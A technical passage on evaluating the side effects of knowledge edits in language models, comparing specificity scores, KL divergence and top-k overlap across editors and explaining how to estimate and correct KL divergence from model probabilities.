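| Unedited model | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 0.046 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 0.448 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 0.659 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 0.761 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 1.032 | 29.4 |

On CounterFact, the comparison score fell by only 2.6 points from the strongest penalty to the weakest, while KL rose from 0.015 to 0.552 nats and the share of prompts with an unchanged top token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. A tester with only the comparison score would see little difference between an edit that changed the top token on about one prompt in twenty and one that changed it on about one in four.

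The comparison score moves so little partly because it measures whether the edit's own answer spreads to other subjects, and most changes are of a different kind. Jeong and colleagues sorted the changes on unrelated CounterFact prompts after 3,000 edits to Llama-3 with their editor, KLOD. The most likely token changed in 55.3% of predictions, but to a token from the edit's answer in only 12.0%. On ZsRE, the corresponding figures were 13.5% and 0.05%.

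Token accuracy on ZsRE rose instead of falling, from 38.5% for the unedited model to 43.4% at λ = 15,000. Exact-answer accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.2%, although the top token had changed on more than half of the prompts. The likely cause is a change of format. Each ZsRE edit trains the model to give a bare answer straight after a question, and the model may do the same on unrelated questions. Its responses would then match the dataset's short answers more often. If so, part of the KL on ZsRE comes from the new format rather than from lost knowledge.

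Liu and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to summarise how well each measure agreed with the penalty. They measured the penalty as the average size of Δk, the shift in the edited layers' outputs for stored keys. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that a measure ranks in the same order as the penalty minus the share it ranks in the opposite order, with an adjustment for ties. It is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

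They published only absolute values, so readers can't tell whether a score moves in the right direction. The table below restores the signs, so a positive value means the measure gets worse as the shift grows.

| Dataset and model | Exact-answer accuracy | Comparison score (CounterFact) or token accuracy (ZsRE) | KL | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Llama-3 | −0.20 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
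| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ZsRE, Llama-3 | −0.73 | −0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ZsRE, GPT-2 XL | −0.70 | −0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ZsRE, Qwen2.5 | −0.33 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that scores based on recorded answers correlate weakly with the penalty. This is true on ZsRE, where the signs of the correlations make the result even worse than it appears from the published figures. But on CounterFact, the comparison score follows the penalty closely on all three models, and perfectly on Qwen2.5.

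### What the yardstick favours

The yardstick measures how much the model has changed internally, while KL and top-k overlap measure how much its output has changed. A strong correlation between them is reassuring, because later layers could have absorbed the internal change, but it is also largely to be expected. A label for one particular harm might not respond to λ at all, which would be correct if the extra change were harmless. The test therefore suits specificity in the strict sense, where any change counts, but it can't show which measure best detects damage.

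The test is also small, since each τ rests on six versions of a model, five edited and one unedited. Including the unedited version favors the distances, because its KL is zero and its overlap is 100% by definition, which guarantees that five of the fifteen pairs are correct. The comparison score orders the five edited versions correctly for all three models. Its τ on Llama-3 is 0.87 rather than 1.00 only because the most lightly edited version scored slightly higher than the unedited one (89.7 against 89.3).

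For Qwen2.5 on ZsRE, the τ values depend on how the yardstick combines the layers. When λ fell from 1,500 to 150, the shift in layer 4 grew from 64 to 397, while the shift in layer 8, the last edited layer, shrank from 92 to 58. The average shift over the five layers grew, but KL fell slightly, from 5.02 to 4.76 nats, which is one reason its τ is 0.73. Measured against layer 8 alone, KL's τ would rise to 0.87 and top-1 overlap's would drop from 1.00 to 0.60.

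There is good reason to distinguish between the layers. In *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 with MEMIT and compared the change made in each layer with the change it caused in layer 8. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.72 for layer 7 and 0.34 for layer 4. A shift in an early layer can therefore change direction considerably before it reaches the later ones, so its size is a poor guide to its effect on the output.

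The results for the λ experiment do not include efficacy, so they do not show how much of the low KL at λ = 1.5 million comes from failed edits. An experiment by Jeong and colleagues partly fills this gap. When they raised the weight of KLOD's penalty on non-target KL from 0.2 to 0.8, top-token agreement with the original model on unrelated prompts rose from 35.3% to 47.4%. The edits succeeded at least 99.6% of the time at every setting, so failed edits can explain little of this rise. Success on reworded prompts fell slightly, from 48.2% to 45.1%.

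### A new reference or a finer scale

Top-1 overlap gives each prompt a true-or-false label, although Liu and colleagues present their measures as continuous alternatives to such judgements. Because it differs from exact-answer accuracy mainly in its reference, we can at least roughly separate the benefit of the new reference from that of a finer scale.

To compare sensitivity, Liu and colleagues divided the gap between each measure's highest and lowest values by its possible range. On CounterFact with Llama-3, this spread was 2.5% for exact-answer accuracy and 25.9% for top-1 overlap. Both measures score each answer as a match or a miss, so a finer scale does not explain the tenfold difference. The spreads for top-5 and top-10 overlap were only slightly larger, at 28.2% and 29.2%. KL has no upper limit, so its spread can't be calculated this way, but its τ was the same as that of top-1 overlap.

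On ZsRE, the coarsest overlap measure, which compares only the top token, was the most sensitive for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. Its spread on Llama-3 was 70.6%, compared with 47.3% for the top 5 and 40.3% for the top 10, and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. On GPT-2 XL, the spread was larger for the top 5 (66.1%) than for the top token (43.6%).

Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from comparing the edited model with the original, and little from giving up labels. This is not certain, because top-1 overlap checks a single token while exact-answer accuracy checks a whole answer, so the two measures differ in more than their reference. The experiment also lacks a continuous score based on recorded answers, such as CounterFact's average gap between the probabilities of the old and the new answer, so it is unclear how much a finer scale would have helped with the same reference.

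Top-1 overlap's advantage over the comparison score also varies by model. The comparison score's spread was 2.6% on Llama-3, 9.4% on GPT-2 XL and 17.3% on Qwen2.5, while top-1 overlap's was 25.9%, 42.1% and 46.2%. By this measure, top-1 overlap was about ten times as sensitive on Llama-3 but less than three times as sensitive on Qwen2.5. Spread is an imperfect measure of sensitivity, because a score with a small spread can still separate two editors if it varies even less by chance.

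### Ten editors on one model

Liu and colleagues then compared ten editors on Llama-3, again with 2,000 edits in one batch. Eight follow the locate-then-edit approach. RLEdit instead trains a second network to produce the weight changes, and WISE stores edits in a separate copy of some weights, which it uses only for prompts that seem to concern an edit. The table leaves out NAMET and PRUNE, whose results were almost identical to MEMIT's.

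| Editor | CounterFact: efficacy | CounterFact: comparison score | CounterFact: KL | CounterFact: top-1 overlap | ZsRE: token accuracy | ZsRE: KL | ZsRE: top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.6 | 0 | 100 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 0.09 | 97.7 | 39.3 | 1.75 | 53.1 |
| RECT | 96.8 | 87.9 | 0.42 | 76.9 | 43.3 | 0.58 | 46.6 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 0.43 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 0.59 | 46.0 |
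| EMMET | 99.8 | 87.3 | 0.54 | 74.4 | 42.7 | 0.69 | 42.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 0.63 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 0.92 | 32.6 |
| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 84.1 | 1.09 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 2.19 | 13.8 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 1.15 | 61.2 | 47.8 | 2.29 | 13.1 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 5.62 | 2.6 | 36.7 | 3.51 | 1.7 |

Liu and colleagues highlight MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which differ by half a point on the comparison score for Llama-3 on CounterFact. However, AlphaEdit's KL is almost 50% higher, and it changed the top token on 5.6% more of the prompts. The researchers attribute these larger changes to AlphaEdit's method of protecting other knowledge, which is only approximate. The comparison score separates the two editors clearly on the other two models. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT scores 73.3 and AlphaEdit 68.6, and on Qwen2.5 they score 73.9 and 67.3.

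The comparison score and KL rank the editors in the same order on CounterFact, from RECT down to RLEdit, except for WISE. Both also show RLEdit's collapse. On Qwen2.5, where the benchmark covers nine editors, the two rankings are identical, including WISE's position. So on CounterFact, KL mostly enlarges differences that already appear in the older comparison score.

On ZsRE, token accuracy and top-1 overlap give conflicting rankings of the editors. AdaEdit and PMET have the highest and second-highest token accuracy, both more than nine points above the unedited model. But they are also among the three editors with the lowest top-1 overlap, keeping the model's original top token on only about 14% and 13% of the prompts.

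WISE has the lowest KL on CounterFact, largely because it hardly edits, with an efficacy of only 18%. Even so, its comparison score is 5.9 points below the unedited model's, while the most likely token changed on only 2.3% of prompts. On at least 3.6% of prompts, then, the model must have switched from preferring the old answer to preferring the edit's answer while its most likely token stayed the same. The comparison score can detect such a switch because it covers both complete answers, including tokens after the first and tokens that aren't the most likely.

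On ZsRE, WISE ranks first by top-1 overlap and seventh by KL. Its overlaps for the top 1, 5 and 10 tokens are all between 53% and 58%, which suggests that it left the model's outputs unchanged on about half of the prompts and changed them drastically on the rest. Average KL reflects the size of these changes, which top-1 overlap doesn't measure. KL is probably the better guide here, because WISE also cut token accuracy on reworded versions of the edited questions from 37.6% to 2.0%.

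### Do the rankings carry over?

Liu and colleagues argue that an editor's side effects should be largely a property of the editor, so a good measure should rank editors similarly on both datasets. They computed Kendall's τ between the two rankings:

| Model | Exact-answer accuracy | KL | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
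| Qwen2.5 | −0.43 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

They also report correlations of −0.09, 0.11 and 0.07 for a second pass-fail score, but these compare the comparison score on CounterFact with token accuracy on ZsRE. Because these are different scores, a low correlation between them is only weak evidence about the stability of either. Exact-answer accuracy is the same score on both datasets, and its rankings are unstable.

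A ranking that is more stable across datasets is not always more accurate. On Llama-3, KL's rankings for the two datasets differ only in where they place WISE, which disturbed far more of the ZsRE prompts than the CounterFact ones. Top-1 overlap gets its 0.97 because it ranks WISE first on both datasets, even though WISE changed the top token on nearly half of the ZsRE prompts.

Small gaps between editors mean little on any of these measures. MEMIT's KL on ZsRE with Llama-3 was 0.59 nats in the editor comparison but 0.66 nats in the λ experiment at the usual λ of 15,000. If the two runs used the same settings, this 0.07-nat difference is variation between runs, and it is almost as large as the gap between MEMIT and EMMET.

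### How editing papers used the measures in 2026

Papers on editing adopted the new reference and distances unevenly. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) kept the dataset's answers for ZsRE and the comparison score for CounterFact. *MetaKE* (2026) defines specificity on ZsRE as the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited and original models give the same top answer.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula as *MetaKE*, but uses the symbol for the correct answer to mean the dataset's answer. An unedited model would score 100% under *MetaKE*'s definition and, on Liu and colleagues' figures for Llama-3, below 40% under the other. Two tables that report "specificity" on ZsRE may therefore not be comparable.

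Huang and colleagues also report KL and top-k overlap, following Liu and colleagues. Their editor, JNO, plans each edit together with related facts that should change and nearby facts that should not. It skips an edit if the planned change would not make the intended answers likely enough. The CounterFact results for Llama-3 were:

| Editor | Comparison score | KL (nats) | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
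| MEMIT | 47.4 | 0.43 | 77.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 65.6 | 0.62 | 71.4 |
| GLAME | 74.3 | 0.56 | 73.4 |
| SUIT | 73.9 | 0.49 | 75.1 |
| JNO | 76.6 | 0.32 | 83.6 |

JNO is best on every measure, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the measure. MEMIT has the worst comparison score of the five and the second-lowest KL. This is probably because the two measures were taken on differently edited models, rather than because they respond differently to the same damage. The comparison scores follow 2,000 successive edits, whereas the distances come from a sample of 200 edit requests. Liu and colleagues also found a KL of 0.43 nats for MEMIT after a single batch of 2,000 edits, when its comparison score was 87.7. The same KL is unlikely to correspond to comparison scores 40 points apart unless the models differed.

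Comparing JNO with and without its check is more informative. The check skipped about 1% of the ZsRE edits, which cut KL from 0.24 to 0.15 nats. Huang and colleagues point out that skipping an edit also changes the model that all later edits build on, so its effect can be larger than its share of the edits. KL improves when edits are skipped, and only the efficacy score reflects the edits that were not made.

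Jeong and colleagues use top-token agreement with the original model as their main specificity score and also report KL. The table gives their results after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3. OVERTONE is another fine-tuning method. General ability is an average over five benchmarks, including mathematics, exam questions and translation.

| Editor | Top-token agreement, unrelated prompts | Target KL, unrelated prompts (nats) | General ability |
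|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 62.1 |
| KLOD | 44.8 | 1.13 | 60.8 |
| UltraEdit | 6.4 | 4.52 | 60.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 15.8 | 4.81 | 25.5 |
| OVERTONE | 1.8 | 9.73 | 42.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 1.9 | 10.14 | 41.9 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 13.91 | 17.5 |

KL's finer scale helps more here than it did in the λ experiment. Once an edit has changed nearly every top token, top-token agreement can barely fall further, and UltraEdit and ROME differ by only about five points. Their KL values differ by a factor of three, as do their general-ability scores. But neither measure predicts general ability reliably. AlphaEdit and UltraEdit have almost the same KL, and AlphaEdit has higher agreement, yet the model edited with AlphaEdit lost more than half of its general ability, while the one edited with UltraEdit lost almost none.

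KL can also rank two badly damaged models in the wrong order. On Qwen2.5, ROME left the model with a general ability of 16.1 and no successful edits, while LocFT-BF kept general ability at 50.1. Yet ROME had the lower target KL on unrelated prompts, at 6.4 nats against 10.7 for LocFT-BF. Liu and colleagues report two similar results. When λ fell from 1,500 to 150 for Qwen2.5 on ZsRE, token accuracy dropped from 39.1% to 23.9%, but KL went down slightly. On GPT-2 XL, WISE cut ZsRE token accuracy from 24.9% to 8.2% while AdaEdit left it unchanged, yet WISE had the lower KL.

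This can happen because forward KL depends on how little probability the original answers have left, not on whether the new output makes sense. Suppose the original model gave "Paris" a probability of 100%. An edited model that gives "Paris" 1% and spreads the rest over random tokens has a KL of 4.6 nats. One that gives "Paris" 0.1% and "Rome" 99.9% has a KL of 6.9 nats, although it still writes fluent sentences. In all three cases, agreement on the most likely token ranked the more damaged model last, so reporting it alongside KL gives some protection against this error.

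## Computing a divergence from the models' probabilities

The KL values that Liu and colleagues used to compare editors cover only the first token after each prompt, so they can miss side effects that appear later in the response. A tester who can read both models' probabilities can also average the distance over every position of a fixed text, or estimate the distance between the models' distributions over complete responses. Both methods cover more of what the models might write but take more computation.

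### One prediction after the prompt

The measurement that takes the least compute needs only one forward pass per model. The tester runs both models on the prompt, reads the two next-token distributions and applies the KL formula over the whole vocabulary. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, this gives 0.163 nats. The value is exact because it involves no sampling, and the computation is fast enough to repeat on thousands of prompts.

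The result measures only the difference in the models' predictions for the next token. Suppose the prompt is instead a question, "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", and both models always begin their answer with "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Their distributions for the first token are identical, so the KL is zero, although the models differ by 0.163 nats when they reach the name of the city. CounterFact mostly avoids this problem because its prompts are unfinished statements and the answer comes next, but the problem remains when a chat model answers questions in full sentences.

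### Every position of a fixed text

Teacher forcing extends the measurement to a longer text, still with one pass through each model. If the text has T tokens, and Pₜ and Qₜ are the models' distributions for token t given the tokens before it, the average is

(1/T) Σₜ D(Pₜ‖Qₜ).

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* compares models this way. Most of its texts are answers the original model wrote by greedy decoding, and the rest are Wikipedia passages.

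The average depends on which token positions it includes, just as a pooled average depends on the mix of prompts. For KLOD on unrelated CounterFact prompts, Jeong and colleagues found 0.135 nats per token within the prompt but 1.126 at the answer. A text with nine predictions in the prompt and one in the answer would average 0.23 nats per token, which describes neither part well.

### Adding up the tokens of a response

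A user sees complete responses, so the most complete measure compares the two models' distributions over those. The whole-response forward KL is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum covers every possible response y to a given prompt. There are infinitely many of them, so nobody can compute this sum directly for a neural language model. The chain rule for KL divergence breaks it into next-token distances, which are easy to compute.

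A model's probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, including that of the special token that ends the response. The log ratio for the response is therefore a sum over its tokens:

ln(P(y)/Q(y)) = Σₜ ln(Pₜ(yₜ)/Qₜ(yₜ)).

The whole-response KL is the average of this sum over responses sampled from P. Now consider all sampled responses that share the same first t − 1 tokens. Their next token follows the distribution Pₜ, so the average log ratio at position t is

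Σᵥ Pₜ(v) ln(Pₜ(v)/Qₜ(v)),

which is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. Averaging over all possible beginnings and adding up the positions gives the chain rule:

D(P‖Q) = average, over responses y sampled from P, of Σₜ D(Pₜ‖Qₜ).

Small differences per token can add up to a large total. If the KL averages 0.01 nats per token and every response has 500 tokens, the whole-response KL is 5 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation at a position with a KL of 0.01 nats is at most about 0.07. But the edited model gives the original's responses only about 0.7% of the probability that the original gives them (e^−5 ≈ 0.007), measured by the geometric mean. The responses may still look similar to a reader, because small differences in wording add to the KL just as differences in content do.

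A whole-response KL also tends to be higher for prompts with longer answers. To compare prompts fairly, a tester can divide the total by the average number of tokens in a response. If the tester cuts responses off after a fixed number of tokens, the result is the KL up to the cutoff. This can't exceed the full value, because every later position adds zero or more.

### Which text the two models should read

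The chain rule holds only if the original model generates the text by random sampling. Suppose a tester asks the models to describe the Eiffel Tower. The original model begins with "Built" 90% of the time and "Located" 10% of the time, and the edited model 80% and 20%. The KL at this first token is 0.037 nats. After "Built", both models describe the tower's construction, and the KLs at the later tokens add up to 0.01 nats on average. After "Located", both models have to name a city, and the later KLs add up to 1 nat on average. The forward KL for the whole response is then 0.037 + 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.146 nats.

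| Text that both models read | Average sum of the next-token forward KLs (nats) |
|---|---|
| Sampled from the original model | 0.146 |
| Greedy response of the original model | 0.047 |
| Sampled from the edited model | 0.245 |

The greedy response always begins with "Built", so measuring only along it misses most of the side effect. Text sampled from the edited model overstates the forward KL here, because it begins with "Located" twice as often as text sampled from the original model. To get the reverse KL, the tester has to sample from the edited model and also compute D(Qₜ‖Pₜ) at each position instead of D(Pₜ‖Qₜ).

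The per-token divergence averaged over text from a dataset measures how much the models' predictions differ on that text, and it lets a tester compare many models on identical tokens. It is neither forward nor reverse KL, because it weights each context by how often the dataset's writers produced it, not by how often either model would. For the same reason, multiplying the average by the length of a typical response does not give a whole-response KL.

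Models can also get stuck in loops when they generate text greedily. When *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* had chat models continue raw Wikipedia text greedily, at least 99% of the sequences from Gemma models and 51% of those from Qwen3-4B repeated more than half of their four-token phrases. A divergence measured on such text would mostly reflect how the models repeat themselves. Putting the passage inside the chat format these models expect solved the problem. The paper's software now rejects any set of texts in which more than 10% of the sequences are this repetitive.

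Forward KL is convenient for checking many edited models because the tester can reuse the same responses from the original model, whereas reverse KL requires new text from each edited model. For both, the sampling settings must match the probabilities in the formula. A tester who samples at a temperature of 0.7 but reads probabilities at a temperature of 1 measures neither divergence. Settings that remove unlikely tokens before sampling can make forward KL infinite if they exclude a token from the edited model that the original can still produce.

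### Estimating the total from sampled responses

The simplest way to estimate a whole-response KL is the Monte Carlo method. The tester samples M responses from the original model, computes each one's probability under the edited model by teacher forcing, and averages the log ratios ln(P(y)/Q(y)). The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true KL. But individual log ratios vary widely and can be negative, so the estimate can be negative even though the true KL cannot.

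Estimating the divergence from sampled responses is noisy even when each response is a single token. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, a draw of "Paris" gives a log ratio of 0.36, "Rome" gives −0.69 and "Vatican" gives −2.01. The true average is 0.163, but the standard deviation of one draw is about 0.45. With ten draws, the standard error is 0.14, almost as large as the average. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the average takes about 750 draws, whereas summing over the vocabulary gives the exact value without sampling.

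Small side effects are the hardest to estimate this way. When two models are close, the variance of the log ratio is about twice the KL, so estimating the KL with a relative error of 10% requires roughly 200/KL responses. That is about 40 responses for a KL of 5 nats, 4,000 for 0.05 nats and 40,000 for 0.005 nats.

Total variation is easier to estimate from the same responses. It equals the average of 1 − Q(y)/P(y) over responses sampled from P, with negative values counted as zero. Each response contributes a number between 0 and 1, so the standard error is at most 0.05 with 100 responses. Total variation has no matching chain rule, so a tester has to compute it from the probabilities of whole responses instead of adding up values for each token.

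### Replacing each log ratio with an exact distance

The plain Monte Carlo estimate uses only the probability of each sampled token, although both models compute probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use all of these probabilities. At each position of a sampled response, they replace the sampled token's log ratio with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions. They then sum these values over the positions and average the sums over the responses. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, this gives 0.163 whichever token the original model samples.

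By the chain rule, this estimate is also unbiased. It can't be negative, because it is a sum of KL divergences. The extra computation is small compared with running the models. The estimate is called the Rao-Blackwellised estimator, after a general result in statistics that replacing a random quantity with its average, given what is already known, never increases its variance. Here, the random quantity is the log ratio of the next token, and the known part is the text so far.

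Amini and colleagues tested the method on two versions of GPT-2, one trained to write film reviews and the other trained further to make those reviews positive. For each of 512 prompts, they sampled 4,000 responses from the second version, so their result corresponds to a reverse KL. The KL averaged 6.76 nats over the prompts. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation of this average was 0.16 for the plain estimate and 0.11 for the new one, so the new estimate had about half the variance. With ten responses per prompt, the standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.03.

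They also claimed to prove that the new estimate never has a higher variance than the plain one. That is true at each position, but not for the sum over a response. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the first paper, reports a counterexample. The original proof ignores the correlations between positions because it replaces the positions of one response with independent copies and later merges them.

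A small example shows why those correlations matter. Suppose the original model answers "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, while the edited model says "Yes" 25% of the time and "No" 75%. After "Yes", both models always end the response. After "No", the original always adds a full stop and the edited model adds one a third of the time. Both end the response after the full stop. The log ratio for "Yes" is ln 2, or 0.693. For "No" followed by a full stop, it is ln(2/3) + ln 3, which is also 0.693, so the plain estimate is exactly right with a single response. The Rao-Blackwellised estimate is 0.144 if the response is "Yes" and 1.242 if it is "No". It also averages 0.693, but it varies a lot because it removes the variation at the first token, which happens to cancel the variation at the second in the plain estimate.

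Such cases seem to be uncommon in practice. Re and colleagues measured the ratio of the new estimate's variance to the plain estimate's for several pairs of models, over responses of up to 256 tokens:

| Models compared | Variance ratio for KL |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 film-review models | 0.86 |
| Tülu-3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2, consecutive rounds of further training | 0.06–0.11 |

The plain estimate had the lower variance on only 1.5% of 4,096 prompts, although the share was 12.3% for Tülu-3. The improvement for GPT-2 is much smaller than Amini and colleagues found on a similar pair of models, so a tester shouldn't expect a fixed gain.

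The method helped most where the two models were closest, which suits the study of edits with small side effects. A ratio of 0.06 means that the plain method would need almost 17 times as many responses for the same precision. This makes sense because a small change ε in the logits produces log ratios of order ε that mostly cancel out, while the exact KL at each position is of order ε². However, none of the pairs differed by a factual edit, and the method may help less with an edit that causes rare but large changes, because the tester still has to sample the contexts where the next-token distances are large, even though the estimator computes each distance exactly.

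Re and colleagues also combine the two estimates as

plain estimate − α × (plain estimate − Rao-Blackwellised estimate).

Setting α to 0 gives the plain estimate, and 1 gives the Rao-Blackwellised one. With the best α, the combination is never worse than the plain estimate. The tester has to estimate the best α, and doing so from the same responses that give the final result can introduce bias. Re and colleagues avoid this by splitting the responses into parts and choosing α for each part from the other parts. On the KL prompts where the Rao-Blackwellised estimate did worse than the plain one, this method lowered the median variance ratio from 1.134 to 0.974.

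### When only the sampled token's probability is available

Some systems store or return only the probability of the token that the model actually wrote. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator is then unavailable, but there are alternatives to the plain log ratio. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three formulas that use only r = Q(y)/P(y) for each response or token y sampled from P:

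k₁ = −ln r, k₂ = ½(ln r)², k₃ = (r − 1) − ln r.

The first is the plain log ratio. The second is never negative and varies less, but it is biased. The third adds r − 1 to the first and remains unbiased, because r − 1 averages zero over samples from P. It is also never negative, because ln r is at most r − 1.

Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate was 20 times the true value for k₁ and 1.42 times for k₂ and k₃. When the true KL was 0.5, it was 2 times the true value for k₁, 1.73 times for k₂ and 1.7 times for k₃. The bias of k₂ was only 0.2% in the first case but 25% in the second. Schulman concluded that k₃ seemed strictly better than k₂, and many libraries for training language models now use k₃.

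The Eiffel Tower example gives a different ranking:

| Estimate | Expected value | Standard deviation of one draw | Draws for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0.163 | 0.45 | About 750 |
| k₂ | 0.113 | 0.28 | Not possible, as it is 31% too low on average |
| k₃ | 0.163 | 0.62 | About 1,460 |
| −ln r + 0.41 × (r − 1) | 0.163 | 0.18 | About 120 |
| Sum over the vocabulary | 0.163 | 0 | None |

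In this example, k₃ needs about twice as many draws as the plain log ratio. The edit made "Vatican" 7.5 times as likely, so a draw of that token gives a k₃ of 4.49, while "Paris" gives 0.06. Normal distributions that overlap closely rarely produce such extreme ratios, but an edit that promotes a rare token does. Giving r − 1 a weight of 0.41 instead of 1 cuts the number of draws to about 120. Calculating this best weight requires both distributions, so a tester would have to estimate it from a pilot sample.

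Amini and colleagues found an even larger problem with whole responses. In their GPT-2 test, k₃ gave 6.28 ± 2.54 nats with one response per prompt, compared with 6.76 ± 0.16 for the plain estimate. Estimating the best weight gave 6.76 ± 0.16, the same as the plain estimate. They attribute the low average to numerical errors and the high variance to rare responses with a very large r. Missing those rare responses would also lower the average, because r − 1 averages zero only if the sample includes them.

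Schulman points out that a tester can use the same samples from P to estimate the reverse KL by averaging r ln r − (r − 1). This estimate is risky when an edit adds new outputs. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Vatican" accounts for 69% of the reverse KL but only 2% of the original model's draws. Fifty draws would miss it 36% of the time, and the estimate would then usually be far too low. Sampling from the edited model avoids this problem because that model produces "Vatican" 15% of the time.

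All three formulas require randomly sampled tokens. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a function that computes k₃ for each token, the result on tokens from any other source does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction. For example, the original model's greedy answer to the Eiffel Tower prompt is always "Paris", which gives a k₁ of 0.36 and a k₃ of 0.06, and repeating the test does not bring either closer to the true value of 0.163. A tester who used the full distributions would get the right value at this position even on greedy text, and only the later contexts would be unrepresentative.

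### Shortened vocabularies

For a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, storing the full distributions for one 500-token response in 32-bit numbers takes about 256 megabytes. A tester who runs both models side by side can compute each distance immediately and discard the probabilities. Otherwise, testers commonly keep only the most likely tokens and merge the rest into a single outcome, called the tail.

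Merging tokens can lower a divergence but can't raise it, by the data-processing inequality. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* measured this loss in 1,312 comparisons of 4,096 positions each, keeping the original model's 64 most likely tokens and merging the rest into a tail. The forward KL over the full vocabulary was 1.003 times the merged value at the median and 1.11 times at the 95th percentile. For total variation, the ratios were 1.001 and 1.07. The error didn't grow or shrink systematically with the size of the divergence.

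These results come mainly from compressed models, in which the changes in probability are spread over many tokens. A factual edit may instead make one token that the original model ranked far down much more likely. Suppose an edit raises such a token from one in a million to 10%, while the rest of the tail stays at 1% and the 64 tokens outside the tail fall proportionally from a combined 99% to 89%. Merging the tail then lowers the forward KL from 0.105 to 0.081 nats. It lowers the reverse KL by 84%, from 1.06 to 0.17 nats.

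Keeping every token that is in either model's top 64 prevents this loss, but the tester then needs both models' probabilities for all those tokens. An interface that returns only each model's own top tokens may not supply them. Dropping the tail and rescaling the rest is worse than merging the tail, because the comparison then omits any probability that moves into it.

### Rounded logits

Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with low precision. Logits in this format are spaced 0.0625 apart between 8 and 16, 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, and 0.25 apart between 32 and 64. A step of 0.25 in one logit changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by 28%, so rounding can distort small differences between models.

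Rounding also creates exact ties. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* found that the two most likely tokens had the same logit at 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy steps, depending on the model and text, with a median of 1.16%. The software breaks a tie by an arbitrary rule, and a negligible change in either logit can change which token it picks. Ties accounted for most of the changed tokens when the models were nearly identical, so a tester could report a side effect that comes only from rounding.

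KL does not jump when a tie breaks, but rounding still adds noise to it. For small changes, KL is about half the variance of the shift in the logits, weighted by the original model's probabilities. If both models' logits had independent rounding errors at intervals of 0.125, rounding alone would produce an average KL of about 0.0013 nats per position. Some edits produce smaller values than this on random contexts, such as 0.0004 nats for OLMo-7B after up to 5 updates per memorised passage. The paper's remedy is to compute the final layer, which produces the logits, in 32-bit precision. The earlier layers can stay in 16 bits, although their rounding errors then remain.

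### Comparing the original model with itself

A tester can measure the remaining noise by running the whole procedure on two copies of the original model. With exact arithmetic, every divergence would be zero and no top token would change. But graphics processors add numbers in different orders depending on the software and on how many prompts they process together, and the order affects the rounding.

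*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* reports that two software implementations running the same unmodified model disagreed on the most likely token at 0.20% of 1,024 positions. That is about two positions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%. A tester who found the same rate for an edited model would have no evidence of a side effect, and would need a much larger baseline to detect a small effect.

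The baseline should reproduce every difference between the two runs except the edit. If the edited model runs in different software or with larger batches, the second copy of the original should too. If the tester saved the edited weights in a lower precision, they should convert the copy's weights the same way. Both comparisons should use the same texts, since rounding matters more where several tokens are almost equally likely.

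For KL, if both values are small and the noise is unrelated to the edit, the tester can roughly correct for the noise by subtracting the baseline, because the variances of independent logit shifts add. An edit with a KL of 0.0020 nats and a baseline of 0.0015 nats would have a side effect of about 0.0005 nats. This estimate is uncertain because both KL values are averages, and their uncertainty depends mainly on the number of separate prompts, since neighbouring positions in the same text often change together.

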